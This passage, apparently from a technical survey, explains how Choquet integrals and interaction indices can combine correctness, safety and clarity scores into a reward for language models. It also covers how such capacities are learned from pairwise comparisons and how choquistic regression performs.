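For correctness this means 0.40 ≥ ½ · (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.20, and the slowest rate is 0.20, as in the list of rates above. A general capacity over 19 attributes has to satisfy nearly five million inequalities, one for each attribute and each set it could join, while a 2-additive capacity has to satisfy only 19. Summing the condition over all attributes shows that the absolute interactions of all pairs add up to at most 1. A few pairs can therefore interact strongly, but the average absolute interaction across all 171 pairs can be no more than 0.006.

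Limiting a capacity to pairs also restricts vetoes. According to Grabisch and Roubens, in *Application of the Choquet Integral in Multicriteria Decision Making*, an attribute is a veto in a 2-additive capacity exactly when three conditions hold:

- It has no negative interactions.
- The other attributes do not interact with each other.
- Each of the others has an importance equal to half its interaction with the veto attribute.

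The veto attribute therefore has an importance of at least one half. A developer who wants safety to cap the total but count for only 0.45 on average needs to put mass on a larger set of attributes.

### Minima and maxima

Grabisch and Roubens also write the 2-additive integral without any negative weights. Each positive interaction becomes a weight on the lower of the two scores, and each negative interaction becomes a weight on the higher one. Each attribute's own score gets whatever is left of its importance after subtracting half its absolute interactions. With c, s and l now standing for the scores, the running example becomes

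total = 0.20 · c + 0.30 · s + 0.10 · l + 0.3 · min(c, s) + 0.1 · max(c, l).

All five weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) point out in *CHOQOLATE* that such weights produce every monotone 2-additive integral and no other integrals. This makes the form convenient for training, because the softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. Their system classifies images by scoring them on named concepts, such as "muzzle" or "license plate", and combining the scores with Choquet integrals.

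The form has a weakness, however. The lower and the higher of two scores always add up to the plain sum of both, so weight can move between them without changing any total. Taking 0.20 from the weights of both c and s and adding 0.20 to both min(c, s) and max(c, s) gives

total = 0 · c + 0.10 · s + 0.10 · l + 0.5 · min(c, s) + 0.2 · max(c, s) + 0.1 · max(c, l).

This is the same function, and A still gets 0.52 and B 0.59. Kazmierczak and colleagues interpret a positive weight on a minimum as complementarity and a positive weight on a maximum as substitutability. By that reading, correctness and safety would now be strong complements and also, to some degree, substitutes. But neither weight has a meaning by itself. The function does determine the difference between them, 0.3 − 0 in the first version and 0.5 − 0.2 in the second, which is the interaction index. It also determines each attribute's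 importance, which equals the attribute's own weight plus half the sum of the minimum and maximum weights it takes part in.

The ambiguity matters when editing a model. Kazmierczak and colleagues remove an unwanted concept by setting every weight that involves it to zero and rescaling the rest, an edit they call unambiguous. Removing correctness from the first version leaves 0.30 for safety and 0.10 for clarity, or 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling. Removing it from the second version leaves 0.10 for each, or 0.50 and 0.50. The same edit would therefore turn two identical reward functions into different ones. However, their training penalises the total weight on minima and maxima, which favours versions that use only one of the two for each pair. The edit also worked well in their tests. On a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, it raised accuracy for the worst-performing group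 from 47% to 68%. Converting the weights to the first version before removing anything would be safer.

### An index of zero can hide an interaction

*On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick, 2008) describes an interaction index of zero as meaning that the criteria do not interact. This is correct for a 2-additive capacity, but it can be badly wrong when larger sets of criteria interact, because the index is an average of numbers that may have opposite signs.

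Consider a reader who wants a claim to have at least two kinds of support out of three: (1) a derivation, (2) a worked example and (3) a source. Let the masses be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for the single attributes, 0.3 for each pair and −0.6 for all three together. The weights are then

| Set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

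Without a source, the derivation and the example are complements (0.7 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.3). With a source, they are substitutes (1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.3), since either of them is nearly enough. Their interaction index is the average of these two values, 0. The other two pairs also have an index of 0, because their values cancel in the same way. The importances are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so a weighted mean with those weights has exactly the same importances and pair indices.

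The two functions nevertheless treat answers differently.

| Derivation, example, source | Choquet integral | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Without a source, the Choquet integral gives a higher score to a balance of derivation and example than to one done fully, and with a source the order reverses. The weighted mean scores the two options equally in both cases. Grabisch's extended index captures this difference, with a value of −0.6 for the three attributes together, but a report that gives only pairwise indices would omit it.

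One remedy is to average the absolute values of the interactions, which here gives 0.3 for derivation and example instead of 0. Ridaoui and colleagues propose an absolute index of this kind for a broader class of models, in which attributes have several levels. They illustrate cancellation with an engineer judging a system on two performance criteria. The engineer insists on both at low levels (complementarity) but is satisfied with one excellent score at high levels (substitution), so the two effects offset each other in a signed index. An absolute index shows that the attributes interact but does not show whether they are complements or substitutes, so it supplements the signed one. For a capacity with few attributes, the simplest check is to print the separate brackets before averaging them.

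### Interaction and correlation

Interaction describes how a combination of scores affects the total score. Unlike correlation, which measures how scores tend to occur together in a collection of answers, it stays the same when the collection changes. For example, correctness and safety may be strongly correlated in medical answers, because answers that get a dose wrong are usually also unsafe. A reader can still treat the two as complements and give little credit for one without the other.

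The two ideas are easy to confuse because the word "redundancy" covers both. In the diagnosis model of *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support*, a negative interaction means that two clinical signs provide overlapping information, so the second adds less once a doctor has observed the first. This interpretation suits a model whose total estimates the probability of a disease. The university director who discounted statistics marks for students strong in mathematics reasoned similarly. But a reward represents what people value, and people may fully value each of two qualities even if one usually predicts the other. Kazmierczak and colleagues go further and treat negative interaction as the natural match for correlated concept scores, but this is a modelling choice that does not follow from the mathematics.

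Very strong correlation can make an interaction irrelevant. If two attributes always have equal scores, the gap between the scores is zero, so the interaction drops out of the 2-additive formula.

### Do the indices describe the integral?

Both indices are calculated only from the capacity, which gives the overall scores of answers that fully satisfy some attributes and completely fail the rest. Most real answers score somewhere in between. Bouyssou and colleagues acknowledge the resulting objection that a user wants to understand the Choquet integral, and an explanation borrowed from cooperative game theory does not take the integral into account.

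Their reply rests on a result from Marichal's 1998 doctoral thesis. If the scores of all attributes except one are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, raising the remaining attribute from 0 to 1 increases the Choquet integral on average by exactly that attribute's importance. For a pair, with the other scores drawn the same way, the interaction index is exactly the average effect of raising both attributes together minus the sum of the average effects of raising each alone.

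This follows from the integral's rising threshold. At threshold t, each of the other attributes still has a value above t with probability 1 − t, independently of the rest. The raised attribute's expected contribution at t is therefore its expected contribution to a random set drawn with that probability, and the integral averages this over all t. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* uses the same sampling rule. The match is specific to the Choquet integral. With the multilinear extension, the same experiment averages over all sets equally, which gives a different index when larger sets have nonzero masses.

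Bouyssou and colleagues also state the result with derivatives. This works for a single attribute, whose importance is the average rate at which the total rises with its score. Pairs need more care because the integral is linear as long as the order of the scores stays fixed, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The interaction appears only at the kinks, where two scores cross. *Approximations of Lovasz extensions and their induced interaction index* (2007) instead bases an index on approximating the integral itself, which is also called the Lovász extension.

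Marichal's result answers the objection only when scores are independent and evenly spread. Bouyssou and colleagues describe a surveillance system for which this assumption fails. The system is judged partly on whether it places an intruder in the right zone and on how precisely it locates the intruder. A system that gets the zone wrong cannot be precise, so some combinations of scores never occur. Bouyssou and colleagues therefore average only over the possible orders of scores.

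This can change the picture considerably. Suppose a chatbot's answers always score higher on safety than on the other two attributes, which is plausible after safety training. Only two of the six orders remain, and the average rates become:

| | Correct | Safe | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six orders | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Safety always highest | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Safety is the most important attribute according to the capacity, but correctness has more influence on the total among these answers. Both rows are useful to a developer because the first describes the whole reward function, including its response to unsafe answers that training might later produce, and the second describes the answers produced so far.

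Such answers also make it impossible to detect the interaction between correctness and safety, because correctness is always the lower score and 0.3 · min(c, s) therefore equals 0.3 · c. Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou (2022) point out in *On the interpretation of the interaction index between criteria* that when preferences leave a capacity undetermined, even the sign of an interaction index may depend on which of the fitting capacities one picks.

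## Common scales and whether data determine the interactions

The Choquet integral sorts an answer's scores before weighting them, so it has to compare the safety score with the correctness score. The comparison makes sense only if the scores are commensurate, which for Bouyssou and colleagues means that the same value has the same meaning on every attribute.

### What sorting presupposes

A weighted sum needs only comparable units, not comparable levels, as Timonin (2015) points out in *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets*. Suppose a more lenient scorer rates the safety of every answer 0.3 higher. If safety has a weight of 0.45, every weighted sum rises by 0.135, so the rankings do not change.

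With the Choquet integral, however, the ranking changes. The lenient scorer gives A the scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.7) and B the scores (0.6, 0.9, 0.5). Under the capacity of the running example, A's total rises from 0.52 to 0.70 and B's from 0.59 to 0.68. A now ranks above B, although the answers are the same and B is still safer than A by the same margin.

Separately trained scorers each learn from their own ratings, and nothing in their training links a 3 for safety to a 3 for correctness. ArmoRM maps the rating scales linearly onto the range from 0 to 1. This gives them the same numerical endpoints, but it doesn't ensure that equal scores on different attributes are equally good, even at the endpoints.

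Timonin (2018), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, argues that the assumption of a common scale is rarely justified in practice. One of his examples is a study of hotel reviews in which guests gave one to five stars for location, cleanliness and other criteria. The study treated four stars for location as equal to four stars for cleanliness, and every one-star step as the same size. Guests may instead have used the stars only to rank hotels within each criterion.

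Percentiles are a possible substitute, since people can match quantities that have nothing in common by comparing how unusual they are. But a percentile depends on which answers are in the collection. After safety training, the median answer may be perfectly safe and only moderately correct, and a percentile scale would give it 0.5 for both safety and correctness.

### Evidence from language-model judges

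A single judge's scores can be uneven across criteria, as Fan and colleagues showed in a November 2026 study. Their judge answers yes or no to whether a response meets a criterion, and the score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They model each score as a baseline, plus a gain if the response really meets the criterion, plus noise. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3. Meeting a criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above average therefore raises an equally weighted reward about two and a half times as much as meeting one whose gain is one standard deviation below. Part of this spread is probably chance, because each gain comes from the few candidate responses to one prompt.

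The imbalance is not always harmful. The summed scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when it favoured the response that met more criteria, compared with 86.44% when it favoured the other response.

In a weighted sum, only the gains matter, because the baselines cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared. In a Choquet integral, the baselines also matter because they help decide which score is lowest. The repair described earlier, which uses the true labels to equalise the gains, also sets every baseline to 0, but it lowers ranking accuracy. The loss was largest with the stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise. With that judge, the share of groups in fully correct order fell from 36.99% to 21.95% on one dataset. Fan and colleagues tested averages, not Choquet integrals. A developer with a few fixed attributes could estimate the gains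 from far more answers, but a common scale on average does not make individual scores comparable.

Yes-or-no verdicts avoid the need to compare intermediate levels across criteria, because when every score is 0 or 1, the total is the weight of the set of criteria met. But verdicts lose information. With Mistral-7B, replacing the raw scores with verdicts cut the share of fully correct groups from 75.30% to 31.41%, largely because of ties.

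### Marginal utility functions

A marginal utility function turns one attribute's raw score into a value on the scale shared by all attributes. With uᵢ for the function of attribute i and xᵢ for its raw score, the model becomes

total = the Choquet integral of (u₁(x₁), u₂(x₂), …, uₙ(xₙ)).

Each attribute's function normally increases, although one for length might rise and then fall. *Commensurate* means that u₁(x₁) is at least u₂(x₂) exactly when the person considers x₁ at least as good a level of the first attribute as x₂ is of the second. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) describes the need for a common scale, or for utility values given in advance, as the main problem in using the Choquet integral to model preferences.

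Bouyssou and colleagues show what these functions add by returning to the students with marks in mathematics, statistics and languages. The dean now prefers (14, 15, 8) to (14, 16, 7), but (9, 16, 7) to (9, 15, 8). No Choquet integral of the raw marks fits both choices. Statistics is the highest mark and languages the lowest for all four students, so the integral reduces to a single weighted sum, in which the mathematics mark cancels within each pair. But if a 14 in mathematics is worth as much as a 16 in statistics, mathematics no longer ranks below statistics for the first two students. The integral can then fit both choices. With a weight of 0.6 for mathematics, for statistics and for the two together, and no weight on languages alone, the preferred student scores 12.8 against 12.4 in the first pair and 12.4 against 12.2 in the second.

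This flexibility makes a good fit weaker evidence for the model. Two comparisons can refute the model when the utility functions are fixed, but when they can be chosen freely, the simplest counterexamples that Bouyssou and colleagues found needed six comparisons on two attributes or eleven on three. They also proved that a Choquet integral with suitable utility functions can fit any consistent ranking of finitely many options on two attributes if, in every pair, one option is better on the first attribute and the other is better on the second.

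### Building the functions from questions

Labreuche and Grabisch start from two reference levels for each attribute, one completely unacceptable (utility 0) and one perfectly satisfactory (utility 1). Each level has to mean the same thing across attributes. To build the utility function for correctness, the analyst describes answers that are unacceptable on everything else and asks how large one improvement in correctness feels compared with another. If going from an unacceptable number of errors to one error feels three times as large as going from one error to none, an answer with one error has a utility of 0.75. The analyst gets the set weights by asking similar questions about answers that are perfect on some attributes and unacceptable on the rest.

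The person compares levels across attributes only at the two reference points, which is easier than deciding whether one factual error is as bad as a vague safety warning. But the questions are about strange answers, and they fail if safety is a veto. An answer that is unacceptable on everything except correctness has the total μ(c) · u(correctness). With a safety veto, μ(c) is 0, so every such answer totals 0 and the person has no improvements in correctness to compare.

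In *Learning preference representations based on Choquet integrals for multicriteria decision making*, Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024) ask for trade-offs instead and learn the utilities before the capacity. Each attribute has a worst, a neutral and a best level. Suppose the neutral raw score is 0.5 for every attribute.

1. Safety drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The person says that raising correctness from 0.5 to 0.6 exactly makes up for it.
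2. Correctness now starts at 0.6, and safety drops from 0.5 to 0.4 again. This time correctness has to rise to 0.8.
3. The steps from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore add the same utility.

The conclusion holds for any capacity that gives correctness alone a positive weight. In every question, correctness is at or above neutral, clarity is neutral, and safety is at or below neutral. The utilities therefore stay in the same order, so correctness and safety each count at a constant rate. Both rises in correctness offset the same loss in safety, so the unknown rates cancel.

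Earlier versions of this method chained many such questions, each starting from the previous answer. Herin and colleagues calculate that the expected squared error in the middle of a chain grows in proportion to the chain's length. They therefore use many two-step chains and fit a smooth increasing curve to all of them. Once the utilities are fixed, fitting the capacity is a separate and easier problem.

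Other methods learn the utility functions and the Choquet integral together from ordinary preferences. *Holistic Preference Learning with the Choquet Integral* (2013) alternates between two linear problems, and *Neural Representation and Learning of Hierarchical 2-additive Choquet Integrals* builds both parts into a neural network. With these methods, people don't have to answer artificial questions, but the common scale must be inferred from their preferences.

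### When preferences reveal the scale

Preferences can sometimes supply a common scale. In the running example, a point of correctness is worth 0.3 more when correctness is below safety than when it is above. Someone who saw only the reader's choices could look for where the trade-off rate changes and conclude that correctness and safety are at equal levels there.

Timonin proves a general version for two attributes without assuming a common scale. If each attribute alone has a weight strictly between 0 and 1, and the two weights do not add up to 1, the preferences determine both utility functions up to a shared shift and stretch. Whether a level of one attribute is at least as good as a level of the other is then the same in every representation. If the weights do add up to 1, the model is a weighted sum and each function can shift separately, so such comparisons have no meaning.

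The scale can therefore be inferred from the interaction, but a developer who uses an integral of fixed scores needs the scale before they can detect an interaction. Without interactions, the weights are arbitrary too, since doubling an attribute's weight and halving its utilities leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Timonin warns that even unlimited data cannot remove this arbitrariness if the preferences lack the necessary structure. With several attributes, importances are comparable only within a group of attributes linked by interactions. Assuming a common scale can make the capacity unique, but the uniqueness then comes from the assumption rather than the data.

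### When one attribute always scores higher

For any number of attributes, *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (Timonin, 2016) also has to exclude the case where the lowest utility of one attribute exceeds the highest utility of another, because the preferences then do not determine a unique capacity.

Two attributes are enough to see why. Suppose safety always scores above correctness. The sorted form then gives

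total = correctness · 1 + (safety − correctness) · μ(s) = (1 − μ(s)) · correctness + μ(s) · safety.

With μ(s) = 0.6, the total for every answer in the data is 0.4 · correctness + 0.6 · safety, which does not depend on μ(c), the weight of correctness alone. The interaction is 1 − μ(c) − μ(s) = 0.4 − μ(c). Because μ(c) can be anything from 0 to 1, the interaction can be anything from −0.6 to +0.4 with the same fit.

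| μ(c) | Interaction | Importance of correctness | Correct 0.5, safe 0.9 | Correct 0.9, safe 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.4 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The fourth column shows an answer like those in the data, and all three capacities give it the same score. The last column shows an answer that is more correct than safe. One capacity limits its score to its safety score, while another gives the safety problem no weight. If training with this reward leads the system to produce such answers, their reward will depend on a number that the data did not constrain.

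More comparisons of the same kind would not determine the interaction, and a different scale could make it look better determined than it is. Suppose a stricter safety scorer lowers every safety score by the same amount, so that some answers now score higher on correctness than on safety. The people's choices still follow 0.4 · correctness + 0.6 · safety. Given enough comparisons on both sides of the point where the two scores are equal, only the capacity with μ(c) = 0.4 and an interaction of exactly zero now fits, even though the same choices left the interaction undetermined on the original scale.

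### When the sign of an interaction is certain

Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou take the utilities as given and ask what a list of stated preferences implies about the capacity. They call a positive interaction *possible* if at least one capacity that fits the preferences has it, and *necessary* if every such capacity does. They apply the same definitions to negative and zero interactions, and argue that only a necessary interaction has a clear interpretation.

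Their strongest results concern binary alternatives, which are either neutral or good on each attribute. If a person states only strict preferences between such alternatives, and some capacity fits them, then some fitting capacity makes the interaction index positive for every set of two or more attributes, so these preferences never require a negative interaction. The result still holds if the person is indifferent between some alternatives, provided the preferences do not imply indifference between the alternative that is good on every attribute and any alternative that is neutral on at least one. Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues conjecture that this condition is also necessary for all the interactions to be positive at once, and they prove it for up to five attributes.

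For example, suppose someone prefers safety and correctness together to safety alone, safety alone to correctness alone, and correctness alone to neither. Weights of 0.9 for safety and 0.8 for correctness fit these preferences, with an interaction of −0.7, but so do weights of 0.2 and 0.1, with an interaction of +0.7. This happens because the preferences fix only the order of the set weights, while the interaction depends on the distances between them.

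A rubric with yes-or-no verdicts produces such alternatives. Under the condition on indifference, a ranking of answers by the criteria they meet therefore cannot prove that two criteria are substitutes. Choice frequencies contain more information. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice are proportional to the difference between the totals, so reliable frequencies could determine the distances between totals. The inferred sign of the interaction would then depend on whether the Bradley-Terry curve describes people's choices correctly.

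Answers with intermediate scores can do better, and Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues give a way to test whether they determine an interaction's sign. A linear program first checks that some capacity fits all the preferences. To test whether an interaction is necessarily positive, one then searches for a fitting capacity whose interaction index is zero or negative. If none exists, the interaction must be positive. With 12 attributes, the search involves 4,094 set weights and 24,564 monotonicity constraints, which they consider manageable for common software.

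The running example does not pass this test. The reader preferred B to A and A′ to B′, and the capacity used so far explains these choices by an interaction of +0.3 between correctness and safety. Another 2-additive capacity also fits both choices. Its masses are 0.2 for correctness, 0.4 for safety, 0.1 for clarity, −0.1 for correctness with safety and 0.4 for safety with clarity, and it scores B above A (0.55 to 0.46) and A′ above B′ (0.74 to 0.71). Under this capacity, correctness and safety are mild substitutes, and the reader gives little credit for clear writing in an unsafe answer. Across all the capacities that fit both choices, the interaction between correctness and safety ranges from about −0.43 to +1. For 2-additive capacities, the choices show only that safety's interactions with correctness and with clarity sum to a positive number.

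### Reporting a range

A developer who publishes an interaction index should therefore publish its range over all capacities that fit about equally well. With the utilities and the scale of the reward fixed, the calculation has three steps:

1. Fit a capacity and record its loss on the preference data.
2. Choose how much extra loss still counts as an equally good fit, for example from how much the loss varies between random samples of the data.
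3. For each pair of attributes, find the smallest and the largest interaction index among the capacities within that limit.

With few attributes, the third step is a routine optimisation because the index is linear in the set weights and the Bradley-Terry loss is convex. If the range includes zero, the data do not determine whether the two attributes are complements or substitutes. The range also depends on the scale, so the developer should repeat the calculation with other plausible utility functions, such as a stricter and a more lenient version of the safety scorer.

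A wide range also indicates which comparisons to collect next. In the running example, clarity varied along with correctness and safety, which made the second explanation possible. Suppose instead that all four answers had a clarity score of 0.2, below their other scores, and the reader made the same two choices. The interaction between correctness and safety would then be positive in every 2-additive capacity that fits those choices.

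## Learning a capacity from comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two options' utilities into the probability that one is chosen over the other. To learn a capacity from comparisons, a developer looks for the weights on sets of attributes that make the recorded choices most probable. If the marginal utility functions are fixed in advance, any local maximum of this probability is also a global maximum.

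### The Choquet integral in the Bradley-Terry formula

Let C(A) be the Choquet integral of answer A's utilities. For two answers to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(γ · (C(A) − C(B))).

The positive scale factor γ serves the same purpose as ArmoRM's learned factor. Without it, even a perfect answer would beat a worthless one with probability only 0.73. A large γ means that people nearly always choose the answer with the higher total.

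In the Möbius form, C(A) is the sum of m(T) times A's lowest score in T. The lowest scores are known numbers once the utilities are fixed, so the total is linear in the unknown masses. Write z(T) for the preferred answer's lowest score in T minus the rejected answer's, and w(T) for γ · m(T). Then

γ · (C(preferred) − C(rejected)) = the sum, over all non-empty sets T, of w(T) · z(T).

The weights w(T) have absorbed the scale factor. Since the masses sum to 1, the weights sum to γ, and dividing them by γ recovers the masses. The monotonicity conditions are linear in the weights too. For each attribute i and each set S without i,

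w(i) + the sum of w(T with i) over all non-empty subsets T of S ≥ 0.

The loss for one comparison is log(1 + exp(−sum of w(T) · z(T))). It is convex in the weights, meaning that the loss at the midpoint between two weight vectors is never above the average of their losses. The total loss over all comparisons is also convex, and the linear constraints define a convex set of allowed weights, so maximum likelihood is a convex problem. It may have many equally good solutions, as when the data leave an interaction undetermined.

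Absorbing the scale makes the problem convex. To see why it isn't convex when the scale is a separate parameter, suppose one comparison has a gap of 0 under one capacity and −0.2 under another. With a scale of 20 for the first and almost 0 for the second, the loss is 0.69 in both cases. Halfway between them, the scale is 10, the gap is −0.1 and the loss is 1.31, whereas a convex loss could not exceed 0.69 there. Ramel, Pichon and Delmotte introduced the substitution in *A Reliable Version of Choquistic Regression based on Evidence Theory* and found that it made fitting about ten times faster on average. Learning the marginal utility functions at the same time makes the problem non-convex again, because the weights then multiply other unknowns.

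### The fit for three attributes

With correctness, safety and clarity there are seven weights and twelve monotonicity conditions. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Convert each answer's raw scores to utilities on the common scale.
2. For each answer, compute the lowest utility in each of the seven non-empty sets.
3. For each comparison, subtract the rejected answer's seven numbers from the preferred answer's. This gives the z(T).
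4. Find the seven weights that minimise the summed loss under the twelve conditions.
5. Add up the weights to get γ, divide by γ to get the masses, and compute the capacity, the importances and the interaction indices from them.

The four conditions for correctness are w(c) ≥ 0, w(c) + w(c, s) ≥ 0, w(c) + w(c, l) ≥ 0 and w(c) + w(c, s) + w(c, l) + w(c, s, l) ≥ 0. Safety and clarity each have four conditions of the same form.

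The reader of the running example preferred B to A and A′ to B′. Step 3 turns these choices into two rows:

| | c | s | l | c, s | c, l | s, l | c, s, l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A′ over B′ | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A weighted sum uses only the first three columns, and in those columns the second row is the first with its signs reversed. With a scale of 20, the capacity of the running example has the weights 6, 6, 4, 6, −2, 0 and 0. It gives the two choices probabilities of 0.80 and 0.73.

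Suppose the fit starts instead from the weighted sum with weights 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, again with a scale of 20. The two choices then have probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57. The slope of the log-likelihood is 0.215 for w(c, s), 0.200 for both w(s, l) and w(c, s, l), and less than 0.05 in size for every other weight. Adding an interaction between correctness and safety therefore improves the fit at almost the same rate as adding one between safety and clarity, which is why these two choices could not determine the sign of either.

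When two comparisons fit perfectly, the scale γ also has no upper limit, because a larger γ always makes both choices more probable. Ramel and colleagues avoid this in classification with a correction by Platt, which replaces fully certain labels with slightly uncertain ones. For N comparisons, the correction would set the target probability to (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 0.75 for two comparisons and 0.999 for a thousand.

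### Choquistic regression

The main test of such a fit predates its possible use in reward models. Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monotone Nonlinear Models using the Choquet Integral*, took logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum, and replaced the sum by a Choquet integral. Their "choquistic" model is

P(yes) = σ(γ · (C(x) − β)),

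where β is the total at which yes and no are equally likely. The Bradley-Terry version has the second answer's total in place of β. Fallah Tehrani and colleagues maximised the likelihood under the monotonicity conditions, with a penalty on the absolute values of the masses. They put all attributes on percentile scales. To limit overfitting, they used k-additive capacities and chose k by cross-validation, which means testing each value on held-out parts of the training data.

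They compared six methods on nine datasets in which better attribute values should plausibly never worsen the outcome. The methods were choquistic regression, logistic regression, two flexible versions of logistic regression that don't guarantee monotonicity, an ensemble of monotone rules, and a decision tree with logistic regressions in its leaves. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over 100 random splits with 80% of the data used for training.

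| Dataset (items, attributes) | Logistic | Choquistic, k chosen | Choquistic, all sets | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (120, 8) | 16.2 | 14.2 | 21.9 | 12.4 |
| Processors (209, 6) | 6.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Breast cancer (286, 7) | 27.7 | 25.0 | 28.5 | 25.7 |
| Fuel consumption (392, 7) | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Job applicants (488, 4) | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Mammograms (961, 5) | 16.6 | 15.8 | 16.3 | 16.0 |
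| Academic hiring (1,000, 4) | 28.4 | 28.1 | 29.0 | 29.1 |
| Lecturers (1,000, 4) | 16.3 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Car evaluation (1,728, 6) | 13.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

With k chosen, choquistic regression beat logistic regression on all nine datasets, and on eight of nine when only 20% of the data was used for training. The unrestricted capacity performed much worse with little data. At 20%, it did worse than logistic regression on five datasets.

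The largest gain by far was on the car evaluation dataset, whose labels came from a hierarchical set of rules rather than from people's choices. On the other eight datasets, the gain ranged from 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. These gains are useful, but they are modest evidence that attributes interact in human judgement.

A better fit is also weaker evidence of interaction than it looks. Suppose the true utility is additive but has diminishing returns to correctness, and safety is independent of correctness and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of min(correctness, safety) at a correctness of x is then x − x²/2, which also flattens as x rises. A model with straight-line utilities can therefore use the minimum to imitate diminishing returns, and so show complementarity where the true utility has none. This is an inference from the formula, and Fallah Tehrani and colleagues did not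 test it. A developer can check for it by also fitting a sum of curved utility functions and seeing whether the interaction still improves predictions.

The fitted indices looked sensible. For fuel consumption, a car's weight had an importance of 0.46, its horsepower 0.25, and its engine displacement about 0. Displacement affects consumption, but it tends to rise with weight and horsepower, so including it presumably did not improve the fit. A reward attribute that overlaps with others could likewise get an importance near 0 even though it matters. In the car evaluation data, attributes from the same branch of the rule hierarchy interacted less than attributes from different branches, so the indices partly recovered the hierarchy's structure, which was not an input to the fit.

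The scale factor γ ranged from 8 for academic hiring to 692 for processors, and ranking the datasets by γ gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. In a reward model, a low γ would mean that the attributes explain people's choices poorly or that the choices are inconsistent.

### A version for rankings

Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and Hüllermeier, in *Preference Learning using the Choquet Integral*, came closer to the setting of a reward model. They started from items with ordered labels, such as bad, good and very good, and turned each pair of items with different labels into a comparison. Their method finds the largest margin M such that each preferred item's total exceeds the other's by at least M, rather than maximising a likelihood. Real data rarely allow all these inequalities to hold, so each item has a slack variable that lets it miss the margin with a penalty. The method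 produces a ranking without choice probabilities.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of items. The algorithm therefore starts with no margin constraints. It solves the problem, adds the most violated constraint, and repeats these two steps until no violation exceeds a small tolerance.

With half the items used for training, the Choquet integral ordered more test pairs correctly than a weighted mean on 13 of 15 datasets. But seven of the 15 datasets were for colours from a single textile dyeing process, so the count overstates the independent evidence. The weighted mean did better on the other two, job applicants (95.0% of pairs against 94.2%) and lecturers (87.1% against 86.1%), where each label is one person's overall judgement of another. The Choquet integral did better on expert ratings of mathematics journals (84.5% against 81.7%), so the results for judgements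 of quality are mixed. However, choquistic regression beat logistic regression on the applicants and lecturers once their labels were reduced to yes and no.

### Uncertainty about a fitted capacity

A predicted probability of 0.6 can mean that people are divided or that there are too few data to tell. Ramel and colleagues separate the two cases by turning the choquistic prediction into a range. For each probability p, they find the weights that best fit the training data among those that give the new item exactly p, and divide the likelihood of those weights by the maximum likelihood over all weights. The resulting curve reaches 1 at the ordinary prediction. The lower end of the range is the prediction minus the area under the curve to its left, and the upper end is the prediction plus the area to its right. With more data, the curve and the range both narrow.

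In an example with 30 training items and two attributes, choquistic regression gave a new item a probability of 0.59, with a range from 0.34 to 0.89. Because this range includes 0.5, the method did not classify the item. Logistic regression gave a probability of 0.85, with a range from 0.57 to 0.96, and classified the item as positive. Its range is narrower because it assumes that the attributes do not interact, so the range is reliable only if that assumption holds.

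On nine datasets, when the method had to give a verdict every time, its error rates were nearly the same as those of ordinary choquistic regression. Allowing it to abstain helped significantly when an abstention received 0.8 of the credit for a correct answer, but not when it received 0.65. On the smallest dataset, which had 73 hamsters, a fifth of them used for training, the method scored 0.63 with abstentions credited at 0.65, slightly less than the 0.65 it would have scored by always abstaining.

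Each prediction requires a new constrained fit for every value of p on a grid, so the method is too slow for scoring the many answers that reinforcement learning produces. The same idea suits an interaction index better, because the developer needs it only once. In the three-attribute model, requiring an index of 0.1 for correctness and safety means requiring

w(c, s) + ½ · w(c, s, l) = 0.1 · (the sum of all seven weights).

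This condition is linear, so the fit stays convex. Repeating the fit for indices from −1 to +1 shows how much each value lowers the likelihood, without fixing the scale of the reward beforehand.

### How flexible the integral is

The number of comparisons needed depends on how many patterns a model can fit. A standard measure of this is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of items that the model can label in every possible yes/no combination by changing its parameters. If a model can fit any labels on 50 items, fitting those 50 labels is no evidence that it will predict new ones.

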